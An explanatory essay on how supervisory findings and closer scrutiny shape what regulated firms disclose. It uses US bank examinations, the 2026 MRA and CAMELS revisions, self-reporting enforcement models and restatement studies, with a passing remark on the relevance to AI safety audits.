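# Whether audit findings that trigger closer scrutiny distort what regulated firms disclose

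## How a supervisory finding leads to closer scrutiny

Supervisors are public bodies that make rules, punish breaches and examine firms, either continuously or at intervals. Their examiners read a firm's records, question its staff and test its controls, and their findings largely determine how they treat the firm until the next examination. A bank with a clean report gets fewer visits and more freedom to expand, while one with a bad report gets more visits, instructions to fix the problems and limits on what it may do.

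This steers examiners towards trouble, but it also gives firms a reason to hide it, since much of what a supervisor knows about a firm comes from the firm. Closer scrutiny can also reveal trouble, because examiners who look harder find losses that the firm would have left out of its accounts. Much of the evidence on which effect is larger, and under what conditions, comes from banking. The answer matters to designers of AI safety audits (outside assessments of an AI developer's models, safeguards or safety practices against stated criteria), who have to decide what a bad finding should trigger.

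Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the rest, as well as the companies that own banks.

### From a quarterly filing to a grade

Tarrow National is an invented bank with $4 billion of assets, $400 million of capital and a large book of loans on office buildings. Because it is a national bank, the OCC supervises it. Every quarter Tarrow files a public call report, formally the Consolidated Report of Condition and Income, which sets out its loans, deposits, earnings and capital. One line is the allowance for credit losses, the sum the bank holds against loans it does not expect to collect in full. Each dollar Tarrow adds to the allowance reduces its earnings and, in the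 end, its capital. Accounting rules constrain the allowance but leave managers a good deal of judgement.

Suppose Tarrow's loan officers expect a group of office loans to lose $20 million, but the call report shows an allowance of only $8 million against them. OCC staff monitor the bank remotely between examinations and see nothing alarming in the filing. Examiners then review a sample of loan files on site, compare recent rents and appraisals with the loan amounts, and conclude that the allowance is $12 million short, a gap equal to 3% of Tarrow's capital.

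Examiners can respond to a weakness formally or informally. A matter requiring attention, or MRA, is a written finding that goes to the board of directors and that the bank must correct. A supervisory observation is an informal remark about a weakness, which the bank may ignore. In August 2026 two of the agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, set the boundary between the two in a final rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention*. Under the rule, examiners who make an observation may not demand an action plan, track what the bank does about it, or turn it into an MRA merely because the bank declined the advice. But they may use the facts behind an observation to support a rating, so Tarrow has some reason to dislike even an observation.

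Findings feed into a grade. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the agencies agree on common standards, devised the grading system in 1979 and last revised it in 1996. Examiners mark six components from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the initials give the system its name, CAMELS:

- capital adequacy, the cushion that absorbs losses;
- asset quality, chiefly the risk that borrowers will not repay;
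- management, meaning how well directors and executives identify and control risks;
- earnings;
- liquidity, the ability to meet withdrawals and other obligations as they fall due;
- sensitivity to market risk, such as a rise in interest rates.

They then give the bank a composite grade on the same scale. This grade is usually close to the component grades, but examiners may weigh some components more heavily than others. The agencies grade more than 8,500 banks and credit unions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026). They keep the grades highly confidential, sharing them with a bank's directors and senior managers but not with its depositors.

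The table gives the five composite grades in the wording that the FFIEC proposed in May 2026 and printed in the Federal Register.

| Grade | Condition of the bank | Response of the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect, with strong financial performance | No cause for concern |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound, with satisfactory performance | Informal and limited |
| 3 | Less than satisfactory performance, or inadequate risk management that results in material financial risk | More than normal supervision, possibly with formal or informal enforcement |
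| 4 | Deficient performance; failure is a distinct possibility | Close attention and, in most cases, formal enforcement |
| 5 | Critically deficient performance; failure is highly probable | Ongoing attention; the bank needs outside help at once |

Tarrow's shortfall affects several component ratings at once. The office loans lower its asset quality rating, and the larger allowance reduces earnings and capital. Its management rating is also at risk because the bank's own reporting was wrong. Under the May 2026 text, unreliable financial or regulatory reporting is enough by itself for a 3 in management, regardless of the size of the loss.

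### What a poor grade changes

Most of the consequences begin when a rating drops from 2 to 3. To count as "well managed", a bank needs a 2 or better for both its composite rating and its management rating, and its parent company needs that status to use its full powers to enter financial businesses and buy financial companies. *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, lists further effects of a rating worse than 2. The bank faces serious supervisory obstacles to acquisitions, loses access to fast-track processing of its applications, faces restrictions on opening branches in other states, and may pay higher premiums for deposit insurance.

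The grade also affects how soon examiners return. The standard interval between on-site examinations is 12 months, but some smaller banks qualify for 18. In September 2026, following an act of Congress, the agencies raised the size limit for the longer interval from $3 billion to $6 billion in assets (Federal Reserve, *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks*, 2026). To qualify, a bank under the limit must still be well managed and well capitalized. When the limit was $3 billion, the OCC (2019) also required a composite grade of 1 or 2, a management grade of 1 or 2, no formal enforcement proceeding or order, and no change of control in the previous 12 months.

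Before September, a bank of Tarrow's size would have been examined every year, however well it did. Under the new limit, Tarrow is examined twice in three years if its grade is good and three times if it is poor, so it now has a longer interval to lose. According to American Banker's *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*, the agencies conceded that a longer interval could delay their detection of a bank's decline. They also have to rely on the bank's filings for longer between examinations.

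Enforcement goes a step beyond an MRA. Under section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, the agencies can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", fine it or, in the FDIC's case, end its deposit insurance. The OCC and FDIC state that merely failing to correct an MRA does not count as such a practice. MRAs are still expensive, because banks respond with new staff, new systems, directors' time and consultants, whose hourly rates the OCC puts at $300 to $1,200 for top firms. The OCC expects its narrower standard for MRAs to save the 986 institutions it supervises more than $100 million a year in total, or roughly $100,000 each on average. The savings will surely be uneven, but they give a tentative indication of what banks had been spending on findings that the OCC no longer thinks worth making.

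### What counts as distortion, and where it can occur

A firm distorts its disclosure when there is a gap between what it reports and what it knows or could cheaply learn. Tarrow's loan officers expect to lose $20 million and its call report allows for $8 million, so the gap is $12 million. If the officers had honestly expected to lose $8 million and the office market had collapsed a month after the filing, the report would have been wrong but not distorted. A bank can also distort its reports by avoiding information. If Tarrow could get a fresh appraisal of a half-empty building for a few thousand dollars, but doesn't order one because a low figure would then be in its files, its reports are distorted even though nobody at the bank has put a larger loss in writing.

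The definition is harder to apply from outside. Researchers can observe later losses and restatements (corrections to figures a bank has already reported), and they can compare a bank's figures before and after an examination. But they seldom know what the bank's managers believed when they signed the filing, so nearly all the evidence on distortion is inference from information that emerged later.

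Scrutiny can affect four kinds of disclosure, though not necessarily in the same way. The first is published accounts, including the call report, which reach depositors and investors as well as supervisors. The second is confidential filings that go only to public authorities, such as reports of suspicious transactions and a bank's written replies to an MRA. The third is what staff tell examiners in conversation. A loan officer, for example, can name the three borrowers who worry her or wait for an examiner to ask about each of them. The fourth is the firm's internal records, including loan grades, appraisals, audit findings and board minutes.

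A bank might be frank in one of these places and guarded in another. The secrecy of ratings may make its managers more willing to talk to examiners without making its published accounts any franker. Internal records are especially important because the other disclosures draw on them. If Tarrow's officers never write down the $20 million, the call report will agree with the loan files, and an examiner who compares the two will find no discrepancy.

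### The rule of August 2026 on supervisory findings

The OCC and FDIC rule, which took effect 60 days after publication, changes which problems lead to an MRA. Examiners may now issue one on either of two grounds. The first is that the bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and the departure has materially harmed its financial condition or, if it continues, "could reasonably be expected to" do so under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. A departure that poses a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, from which the FDIC repays depositors of failed banks, also qualifies. The second ground is an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law or regulation.

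The agencies set a higher standard for enforcement. A practice is unsafe or unsound only if material harm is "likely" or has already happened. They define harm to financial condition as losses or other damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk, which are all the CAMELS components except management. Weak policies, procedures or documentation can still support an MRA, but examiners have to connect them to financial harm with "objective facts and sound reasoning" or point to a breach of law. The threshold also depends on the bank, so a percentage fall in capital that is material at one of the largest banks might not be at a community bank.

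An inaccurate call report can lead to an MRA as a violation of law. Among violations, the agencies intend to issue MRAs only for substantive ones, which include those with a "more than minimal" adverse effect on a bank's financial condition, its customers or the accuracy of its books and records. Misreporting can affect the records this much, depending on the size of the error in absolute terms and relative to the bank. The agencies state that "more than minimal" is a lower threshold than "material", so Tarrow could receive an MRA for misreporting $12 million even if its examiners did not regard a $12 million loss as material harm. This helps accuracy because the bank answers for the misreporting separately from the loss. But someone has to find the error, and a bank that discovers an old one in its filings has a violation to admit. Some commenters asked the agencies to stop basing MRAs on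 problems that a bank's own internal auditors had found; the agencies considered this but did not adopt it.

The agencies received 36 comments on their draft. Supporters argued that a high share of findings concerned matters other than financial risk and that bank employees were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. They expected a written standard to make supervision more consistent and give banks a stronger basis for appeals. One supporter thought that the wide use of MRAs had moved regulatory decisions out of public rulemaking and into private dealings with individual banks. The agencies largely agreed, and added that with fewer findings, examiners and directors can concentrate on those that could cause a bank to fail.

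Critics replied that examiners would raise fewer early warnings. They argued that policies and procedures often deteriorate before the financial figures do, and that by the time material harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent it. The agencies answered that these commenters had not demonstrated such a link, and that it did not match supervisory experience. They also argued that examiners could have issued an MRA under the new standard to Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, for its exposure to a considerable rise in interest rates, because throughout 2022 they could have treated such a rise as reasonably foreseeable.

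That reply shows what the standard permits, but it is weaker evidence of what examiners will do when they must defend each finding with objective facts and the bank can appeal. Interest-rate exposure is also an easier example, because it is a financial risk that examiners can measure. A harder case is Tarrow a year earlier, when examiners notice that the bank has stopped ordering new appraisals but cannot yet connect this to a loss. They make an observation, and Tarrow ignores it. An MRA at that point would have made the bank produce the information that was later missing from its call report. The critics' objection seems strongest for process findings like this, which concern whether a bank is learning what it ought to know.

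In its estimate of the rule's effects, the OCC accepts that the narrower standard "could delay the identification of supervisory risks", leading to higher costs and, in extreme cases, failure. It considers this unlikely, and the FDIC largely agrees, but neither agency quantifies the risk. The narrower standard might also encourage candour, since managers who no longer expect an MRA for every gap in a policy manual may be more willing to discuss such gaps, but that too is untested.

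The FDIC has since extended the approach to consumer protection. *FDIC Shifts Consumer Compliance Exams Toward Legal Violations and Consumer Harm* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that, under guidance of 2 December 2026, the agency will generally reserve MRAs for substantive violations and will class a violation as high-severity only if total restitution exceeds $50,000, up from $10,000. It will also generally pursue enforcement when a bank repeats a previously cited violation, whether or not the earlier citation was an MRA, so a lesser citation can still lead to enforcement later.

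### The revision of CAMELS

The FFIEC took a similar approach to the grades in its May 2026 proposal. The supervisory agencies analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that the management component had influenced the composite most, particularly in recent years. The council proposed deleting the existing instruction that examiners give management "special consideration". It also proposed that weak risk management should generally earn a 3 or worse only where it results in material financial risk, with exceptions for unreliable reporting, failure to safeguard assets and significant breaches of law. The list of factors behind the management grade would no longer include the bank's responsiveness to recommendations from auditors and supervisors.

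Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, welcomed the shift in focus from a bank's processes to its financial condition. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, wanted the council to go further. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026) reports his complaint about "double counting", in which examiners mark a bank down in management for deficiencies that already count against it elsewhere. In Tarrow's case, Gould is right that the management grade adds nothing if it merely repeats the loss on office loans, but it adds information that no other component contains if it reflects that the bank reported $8 million while expecting $20 million.

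The council acknowledged in its Federal Register notice that managers might neglect controls that no longer affect their grade, and that the grades themselves might become less informative. It cites 2025 research by Correia and colleagues in which ratings under the existing system were more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet measures alone. Such ratings give the supervisor a partial check on the balance sheet, so making them less informative matters for disclosure. The more closely examiners tie the grade to financial condition, the more it may depend on figures that the bank prepared, and the more a bank near the line between 2 and 3 stands to gain by making those figures look better. The council expects the drawbacks it identified to be modest. It kept unreliable reporting as a ground for a 3, which provides some protection, at least where examiners catch the misreporting.

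On 4 December the FFIEC (2026) announced its final revisions, which keep the basic structure of CAMELS and focus the grades on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile. The council can only recommend the revisions, and each agency has to adopt them itself. Gould praised them the same day and said the OCC expected to issue its own proposal shortly. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026), OCC examiners will keep using the existing system until the agency completes that process, so a bank like Tarrow will still be graded under the 1996 text.

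## When it pays a firm to report a problem

Suppose that Tarrow National's chief executive learns in March that the allowance for the office loans is $12 million short. The OCC's examiners are due in the autumn. She can tell them now, or say nothing and hope that they sample other files. Her conscience may settle the matter, but a bank that counted only its own costs would weigh five quantities:

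- *d*, the cost of fixing the problem;
- *s*, the cost of the scrutiny that follows if the bank reports the problem itself;
- *t*, the cost of the scrutiny that follows if the supervisor discovers it;
- *f*, the penalty for having concealed it;
- *p*, the chance that the supervisor discovers it.

Reporting costs *d* + *s* for certain. Hiding costs nothing if the examiners miss the problem and *d* + *t* + *f* if they find it, which averages out at *p*(*d* + *t* + *f*). The bank therefore reports if

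*d* + *s* < *p*(*d* + *t* + *f*).

In this invented example, new appraisals and corrected filings cost Tarrow $1 million whether it reports the problem or examiners find it. Scrutiny costs $4 million if the bank reports, counting consultants, managers' time and an acquisition that stalls when the rating drops. It costs $6 million if examiners find the problem, because they will then distrust the bank's other figures too. The penalty for concealment is $5 million, and the chance of discovery is 0.3. These costs exclude the $12 million shortfall because the borrowers will pay or default whatever the bank tells the OCC. Reporting costs 1 + 4 = $5 million and hiding costs an expected 0.3 × (1 + 6 + 5) = $3.6 million, so Tarrow hides the problem.

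The supervisor could get Tarrow to report by going easier on banks that come forward. Reporting becomes cheaper than hiding once *s* drops below 2.6, so at *s* = 2 Tarrow reports. Raising the chance of discovery, *p*, also works. Reporting becomes cheaper once *p* exceeds 5/12, or about 42%. At *p* = 0.5, hiding costs 6 and reporting costs 5. Since *p* combines the chance that examiners open the right files with the chance that they recognise what they see, more visits and more thorough ones can both raise it.

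Whether reporting pays depends heavily on the difference between *s* and *t*. If the OCC responded in the same way however it learned of the problem, with *s* and *t* both at 6, Tarrow would report only if the chance of discovery exceeded 7/12, or about 58%. If there were also no penalty for concealment, reporting would never pay, because hiding would cost less than the 7 that reporting costs unless discovery were certain, when the two would cost the same. A supervisor who becomes stricter about every problem, whoever found it, also discourages reports, because adding 1 to both *s* and *t* raises the cost of reporting by 1 and the cost of hiding by only 0.3.

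### How large the reward for reporting should be

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out the general case in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, an authority examines people at random, fines the offenders it finds, and relies on the average fine to deter others. They then let offenders confess, which means paying a reduced fine and escaping examination. Those who keep quiet face the same risk as before. If the full fine is 10 and the chance of examination is 30%, silence costs 3 on average, so an offender will confess for any fine up to 3. The authority does best to charge exactly 3, because offenders would not confess at a higher fine and a lower one would make offending cheaper than it was.

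The authority gains because it no longer has to examine firms that confess. Suppose 20 of 100 firms have offended and the authority examines 30% of firms. If none confess, it examines 30 firms. If all 20 offenders confess, it examines 30% of the other 80, which is 24. Deterrence stays the same, since an offence still costs 3. Offenders who dislike risk are also better off with a certain fine than with a chance of a larger one.

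This reasoning puts Tarrow's *s* at 2.6, where reporting and hiding cost the same. At *s* = 2 the bank still reports, but misstating its allowance now costs it 3 instead of 3.6, so it has slightly less reason to get the figure right in the first place. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford 2008) reviews models by Robert Innes and Anthony Heyes in which leniency for firms that report can likewise reduce the care they take beforehand. Innes also identified a benefit besides saving on inspections: firms that report damage always clean it up, whereas firms that hide it clean it up only when an inspector finds it.

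The discount has to grow as discovery becomes less likely. With a 10% chance of examination, an offender will confess only if the reduced fine is at most a tenth of the full one. Kaplow and Shavell thought actual discounts were often too small for this reason. They added that some people misjudge the odds or the penalty, some do not know they have broken a rule, and some know that discovery is unlikely in their own case. That last group is a problem for a supervisor who has to set one policy for all banks. If Tarrow knows that examiners rarely sample the branch that holds its bad loans, it may put *p* at 0.1. Hiding then costs 1.2, and Tarrow will report only if the resulting scrutiny costs less than 0.2.

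The theory fits fines better than it fits supervision. Kaplow and Shavell's offenders pay a fine and face nothing further, whereas Tarrow fears the examination itself. In the version of their model with several offences, the authority most often examines people who report nothing, and never examines those who confess to the worst offence. Examinations there serve only to catch false reports, and someone who has admitted the worst has nothing left to hide. A bank supervisor also wants to prevent failures, and Tarrow's admission about its office loans is a reason to look at its other loans. So a supervisor may be able to reduce *s* only so far without neglecting the risk that the report has revealed.

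### The choice not to look

Kaplow and Shavell also assume that offenders know what they have done. A few months earlier, Tarrow's officers had suspicions about the office buildings but no fresh appraisals. If the bank orders no appraisals at that point, it has no findings to conceal, so the supervisor cannot punish it for concealment. If examiners find the loss anyway, Tarrow pays only for the repair and the scrutiny, so its expected cost is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. The table compares this with the other two options, assuming for now that appraisals are free and that there is a loss to find.

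| Terms | Report | Know and hide | Not look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Scrutiny after reporting falls to 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Chance of discovery rises to 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Both changes together | 3 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Scrutiny of 6 whoever finds the problem | 7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Cutting *s* to 2 gives Tarrow enough reason to report a loss it knows about, but not to look for one. Credit for reporting therefore does not always reward a bank for looking. Only the two changes together leave Tarrow better off reporting than not knowing. An alternative is to penalise a bank for not having looked, and with *s* at 2 the extra penalty would have to be more than 3.

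In practice, looking for losses costs money and may turn up nothing. Suppose there is a one in four chance that a given group of loans hides a loss like this one. Even if reporting brought no extra scrutiny, finding and reporting the loss would save Tarrow $1.1 million compared with not knowing about it. The expected saving from looking is therefore about $275,000, and Tarrow would not pay more than that for appraisals.

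An internal review can also make the regulator more likely to discover a problem, because it leaves documents behind and employees learn things that they may pass on. The example ignores this by holding *p* at 0.3. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) analyses mainly this effect. It describes a costly review in which the Coors Brewing Company discovered that beer spilled at its brewery in Golden, Colorado, was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, though it would never have known of the violations without the review.

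They argue that an ordinary fine cannot give a firm the right incentive both to look for problems and to fix what it finds. Suppose a pollution problem does $1 million of harm and has a 30% chance of being discovered if the firm has investigated, but 15% if it has not. The fine must be about $3.3 million for a firm that has investigated to face the full cost of the harm on average. A firm that has not investigated would then pay only $500,000 on average. Investigating also exposes a firm to fines for problems it finds that would cost more to fix than the harm they do. Both effects lead firms to investigate too little. Tarrow would have the same incentive not to look if doing so halved a bank's chance of discovery. Not looking would cost it $1.05 million, so reporting could be cheaper only if the scrutiny it brought cost less than $50,000.

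The remedy in principle is to charge the firm that did not look twice as much, about $6.7 million, so that the average fine is $1 million either way. Regulators seldom know who has looked, however, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three kinds of indirect evidence:

- How the regulator found the violation. Suppose that 70% of the investigating firms that it catches have a revealing document in their files, against 20% of the others. The regulator can then charge a low fine when such a document led it to the violation and a very high one when it did not. With their figures the high fine is eight times the harm. They print the low one as a third of the harm, but their sums balance only if it is one and a third times the harm.
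- Whether the firm disclosed the violation. A firm can prove a violation to the regulator only if it has investigated, so a discount for disclosure rewards looking too.
- Whether the firm would have fixed the problem had it known. An extra fine for problems that were clearly worth fixing punishes ignorance. They call this "inverse negligence".

Of the three proposals, the one about documents is the most surprising when applied to a bank. An internal memo estimating the loss at $20 million would normally count against Tarrow as proof that it knew. Under Pfaff and Sanchirico's scheme, the memo would reduce the penalty because it shows that somebody checked. This is hard to reconcile with a penalty for concealment, which needs such a memo as evidence. The disclosure proposal is the most practical, but Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that firms may disclose minor violations to draw attention away from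 serious ones.

### When a finding brings more inspections

So far *t* has been a single sum, but scrutiny lasts for years and a firm can act to end it. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, used this to explain why US firms seemed to obey environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines small. In his model the regulator keeps two groups of firms, one inspected rarely and the other often. A firm in the first group moves to the second if an inspector catches it breaking the rules. If it then passes an inspection, it has some chance of returning to the first group.

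The prospect of returning to lighter inspection can lead a firm to obey a rule when the fines alone would not. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) gives a case in which obeying costs 200 each period. In the closely inspected group, a violator faces a 50% chance of a fine of 300, or 150 on average, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate. But a clean inspection gives the firm a 90% chance of moving to a group with a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of only 50. If the firm discounts future costs by 10% a period, obeying until it moves and violating afterwards costs about 880, compared with 1,500 for always violating, so it obeys while it is closely inspected. If a clean inspection gives only a 10% chance of moving, the same policy costs about 1,740, which is more than always violating,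 so the firm no longer obeys.

Cason and Gangadharan gave such choices to 114 students at Purdue University. With the 90% chance of release, participants complied 63% of the time in the closely inspected group and 11% in the other. The theory predicts 100% and zero, so the difference was in the predicted direction but much smaller.

Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, argue that nobody has properly documented the surprisingly high compliance that Harrington set out to explain. Raymond (1999), in a reconsideration also called *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, found that Harrington's results may not hold if firms differ and the regulator does not know their costs. Neither objection affects the narrower point that a firm will pay to leave a group that inspectors visit often.

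In Harrington's model, inspectors always learn the truth when they visit, and firms choose only whether to obey, not what to reveal. Tarrow's examiners, however, depend on the bank for much of what they know. A bank outside the closely inspected group therefore has a reason to conceal problems as well as avoid them, because it could spend years in that group. Examiners visit a bank already in the group more often, so *p* is higher, and one more admission adds less scrutiny than the first one did. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the additional scrutiny costs 1 after a report and 2 after a discovery. Reporting a new problem then costs 2 and hiding it costs 4. The same trigger could thus lead well-rated banks to disclose less and poorly rated banks to disclose more.

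Stafford reached a related result by adding self-reporting to Harrington's model. A firm can find an accidental violation and fix it, leaving nothing for a later inspection to detect. Firms in the rarely inspected group never report if they would still face any fine, because they are already in the group they prefer. Firms in the closely inspected group may report to get out of it. In Stafford's illustration, a report gives them an 80% chance of leaving, compared with 20% for a clean inspection. Some firms then stop obeying a separate pollution rule, since reporting is a cheaper way to return to the rarely inspected group. Others start obeying it, because a report does not help a firm whose deliberate violations come to light at the same time. Both effects occur only within narrow ranges of costs, though Stafford points out that nobody knows how many firms fall within those ranges.

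A regulator could instead separate scrutiny from findings. In Friesen's scheme (*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, 2001), the regulator moves firms into the closely inspected group at random and releases them only after a clean inspection. She calculates that this takes fewer inspections than Harrington's scheme. It should also encourage candour, although that was not her purpose, because a firm outside the group could admit a problem without bringing closer inspection on itself.

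Firms can also directly lower *p*, the chance of discovery. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, describes "sanitized areas", redundant but clean parts of a plant that a firm maintains so that an inspector is less likely to find the dirty ones. If Tarrow could spend 1 on tidying its loan files and cut the chance of discovery from 0.3 to 0.1, hiding would cost it 2.2 in total, down from 3.6. Heavier penalties make this spending more attractive. In Heyes' model, more frequent inspections can worsen a firm's performance by encouraging it to become harder to inspect, while more thorough inspections encourage it to be more open.

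### What the comparison leaves out

The inequality covers only two choices, reporting the problem and leaving it alone. Tarrow could also fix it quietly, for instance by adding $3 million to the allowance in each of the next four quarters. If that left no trace, it would cost only 1, less than any figure in the table. But the old call reports would still be wrong, and if examiners were as likely as before to notice, and as severe about it, quiet repair would cost 1 + 0.3 × 11 = 4.3, more than leaving the problem unfixed. The possibility of quiet repair affects how to read the evidence, because a firm that tells its supervisor nothing may still have dealt with the problem.

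An unfixed problem usually does harm of its own. If Tarrow went on lending to the same landlords and lost a further 2 as a result, hiding the problem would cost it 5.6, which is more than reporting would. Tarrow does not count harm to others, such as the Deposit Insurance Fund, and that is the main reason to have a supervisor.

The bank and its supervisor will also deal with each other again. A bank that reports a problem may earn some trust, or it may show examiners where to look next time. The supervisor can bargain too. In Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory Dealing*, an agency tolerates violations in one place to win better compliance in another. Such an arrangement could encourage a bank to be candid, but it could also give it an idea of which problems it can safely ignore.

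Finally, the people who decide what a bank discloses may have motives that differ from the bank's interests. A loan officer may tell an examiner the truth because she thinks it right, even if that hurts her employer, and Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that researchers outside economics attribute much of firms' compliance to social norms and corporate culture. The chief executive may prefer a sure cost of 5 to a 30% chance that the bank loses 12 and she loses her job, or she may hide the loss because she expects to retire before anyone finds it.

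### Predictions

Nobody outside a firm can observe *p*, or what its managers expect scrutiny to cost. But researchers can look at what happens when a rule or an inspection schedule changes, and the model makes several predictions that they could test:

- Reports and recognised losses should increase when discovery becomes more likely, for example shortly before an examination or when examiners start to read more files, and decrease when the intervals between examinations lengthen.
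- Firms just on the safe side of a trigger, such as banks rated 2, should be less forthcoming than similar firms that have already crossed it.
- Where self-identified problems bring the same scrutiny as discovered ones, firms should report mainly what examiners would probably have found anyway.
- A discount for reporting should first bring in problems that firms already know about. Internal searches should increase much less, unless looking earns credit too.
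- Harsher penalties for concealment, with no penalty for ignorance, should leave thinner records, with fewer appraisals and internal audits and more advice given only by word of mouth.

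## What bank examinations reveal about underreported losses

To test those predictions, researchers need to know what a bank first reported and what it later admitted. Restated call reports come closest to providing both, because researchers can compare an amended filing with the original line by line. Most of the research concerns the allowance for credit losses, since bad loans have caused most banking downturns.

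### How a thin allowance flatters a bank

A bank adds to its allowance by booking a provision, an expense that reduces the year's profit. The table shows Tarrow's accounts with the $8 million allowance it reported against its office loans, and with an allowance of $20 million, the amount its loan officers expected to lose. It assumes that the loans total $300 million, Tarrow earned $50 million before provisions, it built the whole allowance this year, and there is no tax.

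| $ million | As reported | As the loan officers expected |
|---|---|---|
| Office loans before the allowance | 300 | 300 |
| Allowance | 8 | 20 |
| Office loans on the balance sheet | 292 | 280 |
| Profit before provisions | 50 | 50 |
| Provision | 8 | 20 |
| Profit | 42 | 30 |
| Capital | 400 | 388 |

Tarrow has overstated its profit by 40% and its capital by about 3%. Suppose the borrowers then default and the $20 million is lost. Tarrow charges it off, removing it from the loans on its books. With the full allowance, the charge-off uses up the allowance without reducing profit, because the bank has already taken the expense. With the thin allowance, Tarrow has to book another $12 million provision then. The total loss is the same either way, but the thin allowance lets Tarrow record most of it later. In the meantime, Tarrow can pay dividends out of overstated profit, keep its rating,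 and hope that rents recover.

Gunther and Moore (2002), in *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams*, describe another incentive for banks to underreport losses. Under the capital rules of the time, the allowance for loan losses counted only towards second-tier capital, and only up to 1.25% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, whereas retained profit counted as first-tier capital. Keeping a dollar out of the allowance therefore improved first-tier capital, the measure supervisors cared about most.

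### Original and revised call reports, 1996 to 1998

Gunther and Moore, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compared two versions of banks' year-end call reports. The first was the version the Federal Reserve originally issued, 70 to 80 days after the reporting date, and the second included all corrections made by May 2000. Their sample covered 25,514 filings from 1996 to 1998 and left out banks less than four years old. They sorted the filings by when each bank's next examination began.

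| Next examination | Capital revised down | Capital revised up | Provisions revised up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the next year | 6.3% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Second quarter | 5.2% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Third quarter | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Fourth quarter | 3.2% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| None that year | 2.8% | 2.1% | 0.7% |

Banks amend filings for many reasons, including clerical mistakes and the findings of their own auditors, and the data did not record the reason for any particular revision. But random mistakes should produce about as many upward corrections to capital as downward ones. The two were fairly close at banks with no examination that year, while downward corrections were nearly three times as common at banks examined in the first quarter. The pattern was sharper among banks whose ratings examiners lowered that quarter, 18.2% of which revised their capital down, compared with 4.2%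 of banks that examiners visited during the year but did not downgrade. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause, because the same examination often produced both the downgrade and the restatement.

Examinations may not be what causes the revisions, since examiners visit troubled banks sooner and those banks might have corrected their accounts anyway. Gunther and Moore first controlled for each bank's size, previous rating and twelve financial ratios, and the link between examinations and revisions remained. Because these controls cannot cover everything examiners know, Gunther and Moore also used the examination schedule. At the time, the 18-month cycle was open only to banks rated 1 or 2 with assets of up to $250 million. A bank near the end of its cycle in December would probably be examined by June whether or not it was in trouble.

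The first step uses the timetable to predict a bank's chance of being examined in the first half of the year. Each additional quarter left in the cycle lowered that chance by about 17 percentage points. The second step relates revisions to the predicted chance, so it leaves out visits that examiners brought forward because something worried them. By this estimate, an examination made a bank about 1.6 percentage points more likely to raise its provisions for the previous year. That effect is small in absolute terms but large relative to the 1.3% of all filings that had such a revision.

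The method assumes that a bank's place in the examination cycle affects revisions only through the examination itself. This seems reasonable, but the estimate would also include corrections that banks made because they knew examiners were about to arrive. Gunther and Moore found no convincing evidence that examinations led to more revisions after a long gap, even though errors might accumulate between visits.

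The corrections were large when banks made them. In the 211 cases where a bank was examined in the first half of the year and raised its provisions, they rose on average from 0.58% to 1.21% of assets. In the 204 of these cases where the bank also restated its profit, the average return on assets fell from 0.58% to 0.04%. At a bank of Tarrow's size, a correction on that scale would be about $25 million, twice its shortfall. These averages cover only the banks that made corrections, and about 98% of the banks examined in the first half did not raise their provisions for the previous year.

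The results for highly rated banks are probably the most important for supervisors, who rely most on these banks' filings because they examine them least often. Of the 336 upward revisions to provisions, 245 were at banks rated 1 or 2, where an examination raised the chance of a revision by about 1.4 percentage points. The estimates for banks rated 3 or worse were larger but less certain because they were based on only 995 filings. The size limit for the longer examination cycle is now 24 times what it was when these examinations took place, so more highly rated banks go longer between examinations.

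Restatements probably understate how much examiners corrected, because a bank can often record a finding in its next call report without revising the old one. The late 1990s were also good years for banks. Gunther and Moore expected underreporting to increase in a downturn, just as troubled banks took up more of examiners' time and left less for routine visits.

### Tougher examiners and failing banks

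Many US banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and the two can grade the same bank differently. In *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?*, Costello, Granja and Weber (2019) used those differences to measure how strict each state's regulator was, then compared restatements by banks under strict and lenient regulators. Their sample covered commercial banks from 2001 to 2010, a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?*, a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where Granja teaches. Banks with a stricter state regulator were significantly more likely to restate their accounts and report lower income. The effect was strongest for banks with riskier assets and in periods leading up to a downturn.

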